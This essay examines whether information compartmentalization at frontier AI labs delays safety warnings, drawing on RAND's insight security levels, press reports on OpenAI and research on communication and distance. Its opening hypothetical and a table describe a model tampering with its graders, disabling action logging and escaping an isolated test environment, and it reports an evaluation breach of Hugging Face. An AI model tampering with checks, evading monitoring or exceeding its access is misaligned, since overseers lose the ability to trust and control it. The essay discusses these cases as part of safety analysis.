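# Does compartmentalization at frontier AI labs keep safety knowledge from the people who need it?

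## The question and the three main answers to it

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Their most valuable secrets are model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and the research techniques behind them. To protect both from theft, labs limit what their employees may know. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which draws on the Financial Times, OpenAI uses a system called "tenting", in which only people approved for a project can see its code and data or discuss it. Some safety researchers worry that such limits also keep news of a dangerous model from colleagues who could do something about it.

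Suppose a researcher works on a restricted project, a new model that most of the company has never heard of. In the logs of a training run, she finds that the model has been altering the tests that grade its work and, in a few cases, has switched off the software that records its actions. An engineer who maintains that software for every training run in the company could fix the weakness in an afternoon and check whether other models have used it. But he isn't approved for the project, so she isn't allowed to tell him about the problem, and he can't ask about it because he doesn't know that the project exists or that anything went wrong. She can ask her manager to request approval for him, or permission to send him a version with the secret details removed, but either request may take days. Or she may not think of him at all, and her team may patch only its own copy of the software.

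### Compartments, silos and safety knowledge

Compartmentalization means dividing an organization's secrets into separate sets, each open only to people approved for that set. NIST, the US standards agency, describes this kind of grouping as "nonhierarchical" in its glossary. Ordinary classification ranks information by sensitivity, with levels such as "secret" and "top secret." Compartments cut across these levels, so a senior researcher may know everything about one model and nothing about another.

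To be "read in" is to have formal approval to know about a restricted project. The usual test for approval is need-to-know, the rule that people get information only if their own task requires it. Under NIST's *need-to-know* entry, an authorized holder of the information decides whether a prospective recipient requires it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, gives an example in which a data researcher wants to know how another team's training recipe depends on the choice of data. She asks, and under formal compartments she receives a sanitized summary, which gives the finding without its secret details. This works because she knows that there is a recipe and what she wants to learn about it. The process works much less well for a warning, because the holder often cannot tell who needs it and the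 person who needs it has no reason to ask.

A silo is a group whose members communicate mostly with one another, whether or not any rule requires it. A team in another city can be a silo even if it keeps no secrets. The difference between silos and formal restrictions matters when something goes wrong, because two teams that never spoke before the lab restricted communication between them probably won't start when it lifts the restriction.

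Safety knowledge is information that would change what someone does to prevent harm from an AI system. What counts depends on the recipient, since a flaw one team already knows about may be what an engineer on another team needs to know. Labs mainly want to hide algorithmic insight, meaning techniques or design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. There would be little to argue about if safety knowledge and algorithmic insight never overlapped, because a lab could then keep its techniques secret and share its safety findings.

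How far they overlap is uncertain. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders rank what lab employees know by how useful it is for safety. They rank the methods labs use to train models to behave well first, along with the problems that come up and the fixes, followed by knowledge of what new models can do, and then algorithms and architecture. They think no publicly known architecture change since GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, matters for understanding whether a model's aims match those of its makers. But they make an exception for reinforcement learning that trains models to reason in written steps, which has been very important for both capability and safety, and which OpenAI was at first secretive about. The details of how labs combine safety training with capability training may be another exception.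 The overlap may therefore be small but still include some of the facts that safety researchers most want.

### Four kinds of safety knowledge and who needs them

The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Kind | Example | Who needs it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | A model in training tampers with its own tests | Researchers on other projects; security staff | Search other logs for the same behavior; pause a run |
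| Failed safeguard | A model reaches the internet from a supposedly isolated test environment | Security staff; other teams that use the environment; executives who relied on it | Close the hole; reconsider approvals that assumed isolation |
| Training error to avoid | A scoring rule rewards a model for cheating | Researchers about to start a similar run | Change the rule before training begins |
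| Dangerous capability | A model can find and exploit unknown software flaws | Executives and boards; security staff; outside evaluators | Delay release; strengthen protection; test independently |

These kinds of knowledge stay useful for different lengths of time. A warning sign can lose most of its value within days, because the model is still running. A training error stays relevant as long as anyone trains models that way, and the person who needs to know about it may not have joined the company yet. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* describes two likely effects of companies keeping such work private: safety teams duplicate one another's effort, and a lab may push capabilities forward without safety techniques that a competitor has kept to itself. Two compartments inside one lab could also duplicate effort.

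Some safety knowledge is also dangerous to pass on, so sharing it as widely as possible is not always right. An exact description of a failed safeguard shows an attacker how to get past it, and a detailed account of a dangerous capability may help someone use it. A security engineer needs to know the steps a model took to get out of its test environment, while a board member needs to know that it got out, how far it went and whether anyone has stopped it. Escalation means passing a warning to someone with the authority to stop or change the work. Boards and executives have that authority, and they can usually decide without learning the underlying technique.

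Outside evaluators, who test models independently of the teams that built them, may need all four kinds and start out knowing the least. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal tests, but much of this remains undisclosed. The problem is worse for systems that a lab uses only in-house, because outsiders cannot try them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that effective oversight of such systems requires evaluation results and incident reports, but grants that companies have legitimate reasons to fear leaks of what they hand over.

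### Three answers

One answer is that tight compartments are themselves a safety measure, because theft spreads dangerous capability to people who may take less care with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND say compartments limit what an attacker gains from any single break-in and reduce the number of people with complete knowledge of the most sensitive techniques. They note that some techniques take few resources to apply to publicly available models, so even a small team could use them. Insiders can also be a threat. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recorder allegedly hidden in an executive conference room, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Researchers took the case as a reason for tighter controls on employee access, as DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026)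 reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*. But the RAND team does not decide which techniques deserve protection, and it says that whether the spread of general improvements in AI is good or bad for society is highly contested. Its work better supports the claim that compartments limit theft than the claim that less theft means more safety.

The opposing answer is that compartmentalization deprives safety work of information and critics. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that the first AI to equal the best humans at every cognitive task will be kept secret for some months. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether it was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of leaders would decide which concerns to take seriously. The paper calls for a public argument for why the system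 is safe, open to comment, and monitored access for at least ten thousand outside researchers. It accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner.

That is a forecast about a future project. For present conditions, Buck and Anders make a more modest guess, that access to a lab's private information helps with safety about as much as seeing 2.5 months ahead would help a well-connected outsider. Lab employees whom Buck asked gave a similar figure, though nobody has done a proper survey. Buck and Anders also think a technical employee's knowledge covers more than half of the gap between what such an outsider knows and what the company's chief executive knows, which would mean that most staff are fairly well informed despite compartmentalization. They expect insiders' advantage to grow if AI begins to speed up AI research, which is also when a two-month delay would do the most harm.

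On a third view, compartments matter less than unclear responsibility, haste and incentives. The warning reaches someone, but that person has a deadline or no clear duty to act. Weeks before OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, on-call staff received an alert and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to argue that AI developers control how risk information travels inside and outside the company, and may have incentives to conceal or distort it.

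Vague rules can also do harm. After OpenAI fired the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026, they wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, about the effect on their former colleagues. They warn that "fear and unclear rules" hold back safety work, and they ask the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI says the three violated protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A strict rule that everyone understood would resolve only part of the letter's complaint, because the three also want close contact with outsiders to continue.

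All three answers could be true of the same lab, but they differ on what would happen if the lab relaxed its rules. Theft might become easier, or warnings might arrive in time and meet informed objections, or very little might change because the recipients were too busy to act. Under looser rules, the engineer two floors down might have fixed the recording software that afternoon, or he might have put the job in a queue behind a product launch.

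### From a rule to a worse decision

The argument that compartmentalization harms safety depends on three causal steps. Rules reduce contact between groups, reduced contact slows the spread of knowledge, and the slower spread leads to worse decisions. Each step needs its own evidence because any one can fail while the others hold. As a rough illustration, if each step held half the time, independently of the others, only one restriction in eight would lead to a worse decision, though that could still be far too many if the decision concerned a dangerous model.

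The best evidence of how rules affect contact would compare who talks to whom before and after a lab introduces a restriction. Testimony is weaker evidence but easier to find. According to SiliconANGLE, one person told the Financial Times that under OpenAI's system "you either had everything or nothing", and added that over time the company briefed more people on what they needed. This is a single unnamed source, who was talking about work in general rather than about warnings. Growth, remote work and new offices can also separate teams, so a fair test has to distinguish their effects from those of secrecy.

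Teams can share knowledge with little contact. A written alert can convey a finding between people who have never met, and one person who knows both teams may pass on more than a dozen joint meetings would. Hunches are harder to share in writing, because a researcher who finds a model's behavior odd but cannot yet say why is more likely to mention it in conversation than to file a report. The number of messages between teams is therefore only a loose measure of how much knowledge they share, and the effect of limiting contact will probably differ between a clear software flaw and a vague suspicion. The restricted team may also need to learn from others, for example that another group saw the same failure last spring.

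The effect on decisions is the hardest to establish. Showing it requires a record of who knew what, when they knew it and what they decided, along with some basis for judging what they would have decided with the missing fact. Delayed information does no harm if it still arrives before the decision, or if the person in charge would have dismissed it anyway. Sharing more information can even make matters worse, because an on-call engineer who receives every team's warnings has less time for each. A case is strong evidence against compartmentalization only if a secrecy rule kept the fact from someone who had the authority to act on it and would probably have done so.

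## How frontier labs restrict information among their own staff

Labs limit what their own employees may know partly because some of their most valuable secrets are very short. A lab can keep model weights, which form a huge file, on guarded servers, but an algorithmic insight may fit in a few lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of attention, the central mechanism in the transformer design behind today's language models. Experts at a RAND workshop told them that such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

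Insights are also scattered. The same training technique may exist in code on several laptops, a design document, a chat thread and the memories of a dozen people. Many techniques are useless unless the engineers who run the training know them. The RAND team found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a lab can't rely on guarding a few obviously valuable insights.

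The team lists 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on model weights. Most of the six new ones involve watching or talking to people. They include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, hiding a microphone in a meeting room, and using friendly questions to draw information out of an unsuspecting researcher at a conference. In a 2016 experiment that the team cites, hired testers tried to pick up sensitive information by sight at 46 companies. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and nearly half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. Limiting how many people know the whole secret helps against these methods, which encryption doesn't stop.

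Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, saying that a company where a thousand people all know every secret is certain to have both a leaker and a spy. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 99 percent if a thousand people know the secret (1 − 0.995^1000), and about 10 percent if twenty do.

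The same calculation applies to warnings. If each employee had a 1 in 200 chance of seeing what was wrong with an odd training result, a thousand readers would almost certainly include someone who saw it, but twenty probably would not. This somewhat understates a small team's chances, because the twenty people on a project usually understand it best, though they may also share blind spots.

### How theft could cause a safety disaster

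Stolen insights are very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold each year. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide one working model. Using the method requires chips, data and skilled engineers, but a thief who lacks them could sell it to someone who has them.

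In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that theft could leave labs less time to make AI safe. A country whose labs are one or two years ahead has a reasonable margin in which to make a dangerous system safe, but with a lead of one or two months, it and its rivals have to race. Theft can reduce the longer lead to the shorter one overnight. In Aschenbrenner's worst case, China steals the weights of a model able to do AI research, just when such models are about to speed up progress enormously. Each side would then have reason to skip precautions for fear that the other would. A thief could also remove any safeguards the lab had built into the model.

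If this is right, a lab that shares every warning freely but loses its secrets may not have time to act on the warnings. That is a serious reason to accept some loss of communication. The argument assumes that the leading lab would use its lead to work on safety, but it might use it to develop products or get further ahead.

Aschenbrenner also considers the objection that security slows research. He replies that a country does better to work at 90 percent speed and keep its advantage than to work at full speed and have everything stolen. This is persuasive about research speed, but it doesn't address delays to safety warnings, such as news that a model is sabotaging its monitoring. Missing such a warning may be a much larger loss than a 10 percent slowdown in research.

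He thought labs could protect their secrets. He estimated that probably only dozens of people at a given lab needed the implementation details of any one breakthrough, while thousands across the labs had access to the most important secrets. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their secrets even though employees could destroy the firm's edge in an hour's conversation with a competitor. As an example of the threat to labs, he cited the arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google. To protect against the most capable states, he wanted much stronger measures, including security clearances, constant monitoring, work in secure government-style facilities and "rigid information siloing".

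### RAND's five levels

The July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describes what such protection would involve. It sets out five insight security levels (ISLs), each matched to a stronger attacker than the last. A lab at ISL4 also takes all the measures in the three levels below it. To use the framework, a lab decides which insights to protect and from whom, then looks up the measures it would need.

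At ISL1 a lab has ordinary good security but no compartments. Outsiders have trouble getting in, but any employee can read any team's research.

ISL2 introduces need-to-know as a practice that managers enforce, and anyone who wants to share information more widely has to justify it. The RAND team lists this among the measures with a minimal burden, but also calls it a meaningful departure from the open culture of many organizations. It may be the most important of the five steps for safety knowledge, because researchers now need a reason to look at another team's files. At ISL1, they can browse those files and notice a problem that nobody thought to tell them about.

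At ISL3, compartmentalization becomes formal. The lab documents each compartment, keeps a list of the people approved for it and gives it a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents. The key that matches codewords to projects is also secret. Employees sign a separate nondisclosure agreement for each compartment, and software enforces the lists and records what passes between compartments. The RAND team expects staff to notice the constraints at this level, but considers them comparable to those defense contractors already work under.

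Under ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so breaking into one does not expose the others. The operating system tracks copies of sensitive files and documents that draw on them, and stops people from saving them in unapproved locations. Opening the most sensitive material requires two people. Employees also face limits on foreign travel, must report relationships that might expose them to pressure, and are searched when they leave secure areas.

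At ISL5, people in the most sensitive compartments work in only one compartment, in isolated buildings, and cannot work remotely. The lab may require them to live on site. They rarely move between compartments, and a move may involve a cooling-off period. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this separation is particularly difficult in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. It also prevents employees from knowing two projects well enough to see that both have the same fault.

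### How Dr. Chen gets her answer

RAND follows one request through all of these arrangements. Dr. Chen, the data researcher in its scenario, wants to know about another team's training recipe. The table shows how many other people have to act before she gets her answer, with a range where the scenario allows one person to do two jobs.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People between her and the answer | Approvals | What she receives |
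|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security system | None in particular | 1: a colleague on the other team | 0 | The full recipe, in a shared chat channel |
| ISL1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | 1: the same colleague | 0 | The full recipe, from the other team's files |
| ISL2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and $10,000 | 2: her manager and the other team's lead | 2, both informal | A summary |
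| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | 2: the compartment's owner and a researcher who writes the summary | 1, formal | A sanitized summary, through a logged channel |
| ISL4 | 100 specialists with a year and $10 million | 2 to 5: two approvers, perhaps a separate writer and two people to run the transfer | 2, formal | A sanitized summary with a hidden mark that identifies her copy |
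| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and $1 billion | 4 to 8: an administrator, two researchers and a security officer, perhaps also two approvers and two people for the handover | 3, formal | A sanitized summary on a storage device that staff hand over in person |

The ISL3 scenario doesn't mention her manager. If she still has to go through the manager first, as at ISL2, that adds a person and an approval at each of the three highest levels. ISL5 keeps the two approvals from ISL4 and adds a third, the security officer's review. RAND gives no waiting times, so it's possible to count the people who can hold up a request but not to tell how long the delay would be.

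Between ISL2 and ISL5, the number of people involved rises fairly slowly, but their knowledge of one another's work falls much faster. At ISL2, a staff member with a question can have her manager call the other team's lead, who may say that she is asking the wrong question and that the recipe has a different problem she should know about. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works in the other compartment, and the administrator who handles her request isn't cleared for its technical content, so he or she can forward the question but can't tell whether it is urgent.

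Dr. Chen gets an answer every time she asks, but a warning that nobody requested would be harder to deliver. If the recipe team at ISL5 found a fault that could affect other projects, its members might not know which other compartments train models in a similar way, or who works there. They would have to send the warning through people who don't understand it, to recipients they can't name. RAND describes a procedure for transferring information but has no scenario for this kind of warning.

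The monitoring could also hinder safety research. At ISL3, the first transfer between two compartments sets off an alert, and the system flags requests for material from many compartments as possible theft. A safety researcher who asked every project whether its models had tampered with their tests would produce the same pattern. The lab could approve her search in advance, but only if someone foresaw the need for it.

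### How RAND arrived at the levels

The levels are based mostly on expert judgment. RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten participants attended in person, and another ten contributed separately in writing. Its researchers also did eight 45-minute interviews and a targeted review of published work. The experts rated which attacks were feasible for which attackers and which defenses worked. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong.

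Most of the workshop's participants were security specialists. RAND lists four security engineers, four security leaders, three experts in human intelligence, three in hardware security, one in AI research and one in AI safety. The report is about theft, so the workshop concentrated on what counts as an insight, who could steal one and which measures reduce the risk. The experts strongly agreed that compartments are essential for stopping thieves, but the group included almost nobody whose job is to notice dangerous behavior in models.

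Even this group disagreed sharply over measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would have major drawbacks, but they disagreed on whether the benefit outweighed the drawbacks for a particular organization. They were similarly split over physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worthwhile, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential against hostile states.

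RAND can say that ISL4 and ISL5 would probably reshape how a lab works, but not how much research the lab would lose, because nobody at the workshop measured that. The forum post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that security strong enough to keep out states would slow safety research a lot, along with capabilities research. This prediction is also a judgment, but a lab that counted only delays to its next model could easily overlook the slowdown in safety research.

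### No exemption for safety findings

The RAND framework does not exempt safety information from these controls. At ISL2, labs are to protect whistleblowers who report security concerns, including abuses by insiders. An employee who suspects a colleague of copying files therefore has a protected channel, but one who thinks a model is deceiving its testers has none unless the lab creates it.

Several of the controls would probably restrict safety knowledge. ISL1 already calls for nondisclosure agreements that cover "design and evaluation artifacts" closely related to an insight, which could include the results of safety tests. RAND's scheme for analyzing the workshop discussions counts knowledge of what does not work as part of an insight's value, so a failed experiment could be as secret as a successful one. The report gives reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models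 on people's judgments of their answers, as an example of an insight worth stealing, but it is also one of the main methods for making models behave well. The report also suggests that a lab might draw a boundary around techniques specific to potentially dangerous capabilities, which are the capabilities that safety staff most need to hear about.

Labs could still make exceptions. The controls apply only to insights that a lab chooses to protect, so it could let staff share warnings about a model's behavior freely once the technical details are removed. ISL3 provides for temporary access to a compartment, and ISL4 allows logged exemptions from the limits on copying files. But ISL5's operational constraints are "not open to exceptions", even when systems are down or a critical problem arises. A lab that adopted ISL5 as written would therefore need to set up its route for safety warnings before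 an emergency.

### What is known about the labs' own practice

The public evidence about OpenAI is mainly a press report. In July 2025 the Financial Times described the company's system of "information tenting". Several other outlets summarized the article, but their summaries don't independently confirm it. The article's sources were several people close to OpenAI, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. These people dated the tightening of security to 2024 and said it sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

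The best-known tent covered o1, a model that OpenAI developed under the codename Strawberry. Only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. Safety researchers had good reason to want to know about o1, because it came from the reinforcement learning on written reasoning that Buck and Anders count as an exception. The press accounts don't establish whether OpenAI's own safety staff were cleared for the project.

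The complaint that staff had access to everything or nothing is as much about how information was divided as about how strictly it was restricted. If an engineer needs one fact about a project but can only get it by seeing the whole project, a careful manager will refuse. The later loosening that the same source described should make it easier to share a single finding. SiliconANGLE also reports that the restrictions made work between teams harder and slowed development, though it gives no figures.

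The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that the company described the changes as part of a broader investment in security, not a response to any specific incident. This is in some tension with the unnamed sources' account of DeepSeek's influence. That account is also odd because OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which here means training its model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Anyone with access to the product can attempt that, and keeping employees from talking to each other does nothing to prevent it. Tents protect against spies and leakers, which US officials had also warned about.

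Of OpenAI's reported measures, project-by-project clearance resembles RAND's ISL3, while fingerprint scanners and systems cut off from the internet first appear at ISL4. These measures alone don't put OpenAI at ISL4, which requires much more.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that the company had discovered ways to make training more efficient, called "compute multipliers", and told employees about each one only if they needed to know. Very few employees could therefore leak all of these secrets, though more could leak one. He compared this to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work and encouraged other AI companies to do the same. He also admitted that a state would succeed in stealing Anthropic's model weights if it made that its top priority.

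The limit Amodei described applied to efficiency techniques, and he said nothing about restricting safety findings. But later in the interview, he said that work on alignment, which aims to give models the goals their makers intend, is often hard to distinguish from work on capabilities. He also said that if research into the inner workings of models turned out to improve their capabilities, Anthropic might choose not to talk about it.

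We can't infer Anthropic's current policy from this interview. The measures were only a few months old at the time, and Amodei was comparing his company with others of about 150 people. In a group of that size, someone with a worry can often find the right colleague by asking around. Anthropic has since grown much larger. By Amodei's argument about leakers and spies, this growth gives the company more reason to compartmentalize information. It also means that more employees would never hear of one another's work by chance.

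Much less is publicly known about how Google DeepMind and Meta restrict information among their staff. The closest thing to a company policy is Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which in 2024 set out security levels from 0 to 4. Aschenbrenner reports that the company admitted to being at level 0, although he thought its security might be the best of any lab's because it could use Google's infrastructure. The levels concern the protection of model weights, so they don't show which employees could learn about which projects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it likely that many AI developers already have the measures in ISL1 and ISL2. If that general expectation holds for Google DeepMind and Meta, both practice at least an informal kind of need-to-know, but it isn't a finding about either company.

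Outsiders learn little about these restrictions partly because, according to Amodei, companies have to do much of their security work quietly, whereas they can advertise their safety research and use it to attract staff. As a result, impressions of the labs can differ widely. In a 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner wrote that the labs had basically no siloing, a year after Amodei had described siloing at Anthropic.

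## How technical communication falls with distance

No AI lab seems to have published figures on who talked to whom before and after it compartmentalized a project. The closest substitute is decades of research on physical distance, which also reduces contact between groups. This research can't show what a secrecy rule does, but it can show how quickly technical contact falls with distance when nobody forbids it, and whether knowledge stops spreading too.

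Thomas Allen, a management professor at MIT, did the best-known work on how distance affects technical communication. His book *Managing the Flow of Technology* (Allen, 1984; first published in 1977) summarized more than a decade of studies of communication in science and engineering organizations. His most famous result, the Allen curve, shows that two colleagues are less likely to talk about technical matters the farther apart their desks are.

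### How Allen drew the curve

Allen asked scientists and engineers in R&D laboratories whom they had talked to about technical subjects. *Organizational Integration of New Technical Staff* (Lee and Allen, 1981), a related study that did not measure distance, describes how such a survey works. It covered all 345 technical professionals at a chemical company's R&D site over fifteen weeks. On randomly chosen days, each person received a list of the whole technical staff and ticked the colleagues they had discussed a scientific or technical subject with that day. About 90 percent of those at work replied. Both parties reported 68 percent of the conversations. Only one party reported the rest, perhaps because the other had forgotten the exchange by evening or hadn't thought of it as technical, so a passing remark may be an unreliable way to convey anything important.

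For the curve, Allen also measured the distance between each pair of people along the route they would walk from one desk to the other, since a colleague on the far side of a wall may be a long walk away. He then sorted the pairs into intervals three meters wide. As Sosa, Eppinger and colleagues explain in *Factors That Influence Technical Communication in Distributed Product Development* (2002), he divided the number of people who communicated at least once a week by the number available at that distance. If, hypothetically, 200 pairs sat between 9 and 12 meters apart and 20 of them talked every week, the probability for that interval would be 10 percent.

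The 180 pairs that did not talk matter as much as the 20 that did. A survey that asks people only about their existing contacts can measure how often they talk, but not how many contacts never formed.

The graph in Allen's lecture slides, *Knowledge Management*, has a vertical scale that stops at 0.25, so even people at neighboring desks had at most about a one in four chance of a technical conversation in a given week. The curve drops steeply with distance and is nearly flat by 50 meters. In a passage that Sosa and colleagues quote, Allen put the limit closer, writing that separation has a real effect "only within the first thirty meters". Beyond that, more distance makes little difference because there is little contact left to lose. If the same holds at an AI lab, moving a team from the next row of desks to the far end of the floor could reduce contact more than moving it from there to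 another building.

### Shared departments and gatekeepers

Organizational ties also affect who talks to whom. In Allen's data, two people in the same department were more likely to talk than two people in different departments, though the chance fell with distance in both cases. The benefit of a shared department shrinks as the department grows, because it is harder to keep up with fifty colleagues than with five. The benefit of a shared project depends on how interdependent the two people's work is.

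Time in the organization also matters. Lee and Allen compared staff who had been at the chemical company for less than two years with those who had been there longer. The newcomers talked to colleagues in their own division about as much as the veterans did, but newcomers who developed products and processes had fewer than a third of the veterans' contacts with other divisions. A lab that hires quickly will therefore have many employees with few ties to other groups, even if it has no secrecy rules.

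Allen also found that knowledge from outside a group could be hard to use. In his studies of "twin" projects, where teams at two companies worked on the same problem, ideas from colleagues inside the organization were associated with better results and ideas from outside experts with worse ones. He thought this was because each organization defines technical problems in its own way, which outsiders don't fully understand, and that the same difficulty arose between groups inside one organization. If he was right, a sanitized summary passed between compartments may arrive intact and still not make sense to its readers, because they don't know what the writers took for granted.

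Some people, whom Allen called gatekeepers, bridge this gap by bringing outside information into a group and passing it on. He identified the staff others talked to most and compared them with their colleagues. In nine of ten laboratories, they read significantly more refereed journals. They also had significantly more outside contacts in all seven laboratories where he compared these. They were among the best technical performers and usually worked at the first level of supervision or below. Colleagues knew who they were and found them approachable, but according to Allen's slides, gatekeepers "cannot be created by management."

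These comparisons suggest that need-to-know rules could exclude people who would help catch a problem. A manager who draws up an access list looks at each person's task, but a gatekeeper is useful because of what he or she learns outside it. The list might include everyone who does the work and leave out the one engineer who would have recognized the problem from another project. A lab could also use gatekeepers deliberately to carry warnings, but only if it knew who they were and cleared them for access. The comparisons don't prove that gatekeepers make a laboratory work better, however, since able people may read more and attract more questions.

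### Whether phone and e-mail make up for distance

Allen thought that people who sit far apart mostly don't make up for the distance by calling or writing to each other. If they did, the Allen curve would matter much less. He held that communication declined with distance in much the same way whatever medium people used, because those who often met in person also tended to phone each other. Sosa and colleagues cite a similar observation by Arnoud De Meyer, who studied international R&D and found that people phoned only colleagues they already knew well and met regularly, unless they just had simple data to pass on. Allen also thought the phone limited how much people could convey, especially when the information was complex.

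Sosa and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. In 1995 they interviewed people working on development projects at three telecommunications companies, one each from Europe, Asia and North America. The interviews covered 30 sites in 13 countries. Respondents named the people they communicated with, estimated how often they used each medium, and rated how important each relationship was to their work. The researchers obtained complete information on 485 pairs of people.

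Face-to-face, phone and e-mail communication all fell with distance, and face-to-face contact fell fastest. The phone's share of contact rose with distance up to about 3,000 kilometers and then declined, probably because of time zones, while e-mail's share kept rising. People partly switched to other media, but total communication still fell. The evidence that people who meet often also call or e-mail often was weaker, with correlations of only 0.245 between the frequency of meetings and phone calls and 0.172 between meetings and e-mail.

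Pairs also communicated more in every medium when they rated their working relationship as more important, or when they had a strong organizational tie, such as a shared function or project. This is encouraging for planned work across sites but less so for warnings, because the discoverer of a fault often doesn't depend on the work of the engineer who needs to hear about it. About 70 percent of the relationships that the researchers could classify were mainly for coordination, such as passing on a changed specification, and only 13 percent were mainly for working out an unclear problem together.

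The study is seriously limited for this purpose because it included only pairs who already communicated. It can show how distance affects existing contacts, but not how many contacts distance prevented. It also predates workplace chat and everyday video calls, so studies of remote work are a better guide to those.

### Does distance cause the silence?

Companies usually seat people together because those people need to talk, and this alone would produce a curve like Allen's even if distance had no effect. Christophe Van den Bulte and Rudy Moenaert argued on similar grounds in 1998 that earlier research didn't justify confidence that distance was a major barrier in R&D. They studied a technology company that moved its R&D teams into one place. As Sosa and colleagues report, the R&D staff then talked to one another more. But they talked to the marketing department as often as before, although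 it was now farther away.

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) offers a cleaner test because it studies laboratory moves that nobody chose for the sake of collaboration. The university had to remove asbestos from its buildings on the Jussieu campus in Paris. From 1997, a separate agency moved the laboratories in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice and with little regard for the researchers' wishes. The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories in the same building for the first time and separated 248 pairs that had shared one.

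Catalini matched almost 40,000 publications to the laboratories and compared each pair of laboratories before and after its move, allowing for changes that affected the whole campus in a given year. Once two laboratories shared a building, their chance of publishing together in a given year rose by about 1.5 percentage points. The average for all pairs was only 0.4 percent, and Catalini describes the effect as making collaboration 3.5 times more likely. Pairs that were about to become neighbors showed no rise, which suggests that the laboratories hadn't arranged the moves to suit their plans. The rise took at least two years to appear.

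The effect came mostly from laboratories that had worked on different topics and cited different papers. Catalini attributes this to search costs, the effort of finding a suitable partner. He argues that researchers in the same field already meet at conferences and read the same journals, while a physicist may need to share a staircase with a chemist to learn what the chemist does. Even a short meeting can reduce this effort. In an experiment he cites, researchers at one university who were randomly placed in the same room for a 90-minute session were 75 percent more likely to apply for a grant together.

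Catalini found no significant decline in collaboration between laboratories that moved apart. A decline would be expected if proximity helped mainly by making joint work easier to carry out. He concluded that people who already know each other's work can continue at a distance. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, similarly concludes that proximity matters for starting relationships and much less for keeping them. The evidence that it matters less for keeping them is weaker. Catalini's estimate is imprecise enough to allow for a fall of about 0.7 percentage points, which is large next to an average of 0.4 percent. There was also some sign that separation reduced collaboration between laboratories with similar interests.

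Separated laboratories may have kept writing papers together, but they came to cite less of the same literature. Catalini measured the overlap in what two laboratories cited, excluding their joint papers. It shrank between laboratories that had moved apart and grew between new neighbors after two years or more. This overlap is more relevant to the concern about safety knowledge than the number of joint papers is. Two teams that share a project have a reason to stay in touch about it, but a warning often depends on a general sense of what the other team is doing, and that sense seems to fade even when the project continues.

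### Twenty meters in a co-working building

In *Proximate (Co-)Working*, Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023) studied shorter distances and the spread of knowledge rather than joint publications. Their sample was 251 startups in a large American co-working building, where managers filled each vacant office from a waiting list. They checked that startups with similar businesses had not ended up closer together. They used floor plans to measure the walking distance between offices for 10,840 pairs of startups on the same floor, then looked at whether one startup in a pair adopted a web technology that the other already used.

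This happened in 53 percent of pairs. It was 2.2 percentage points more likely when the startups were within 20 meters of each other, after the researchers accounted for other characteristics of the pair. Startups more than 20 meters apart on the same floor had no more influence on each other than startups on different floors. These results agree with Allen's, even though Allen measured conversations in laboratories decades earlier and these researchers measured software choices by small companies that were free to e-mail anyone.

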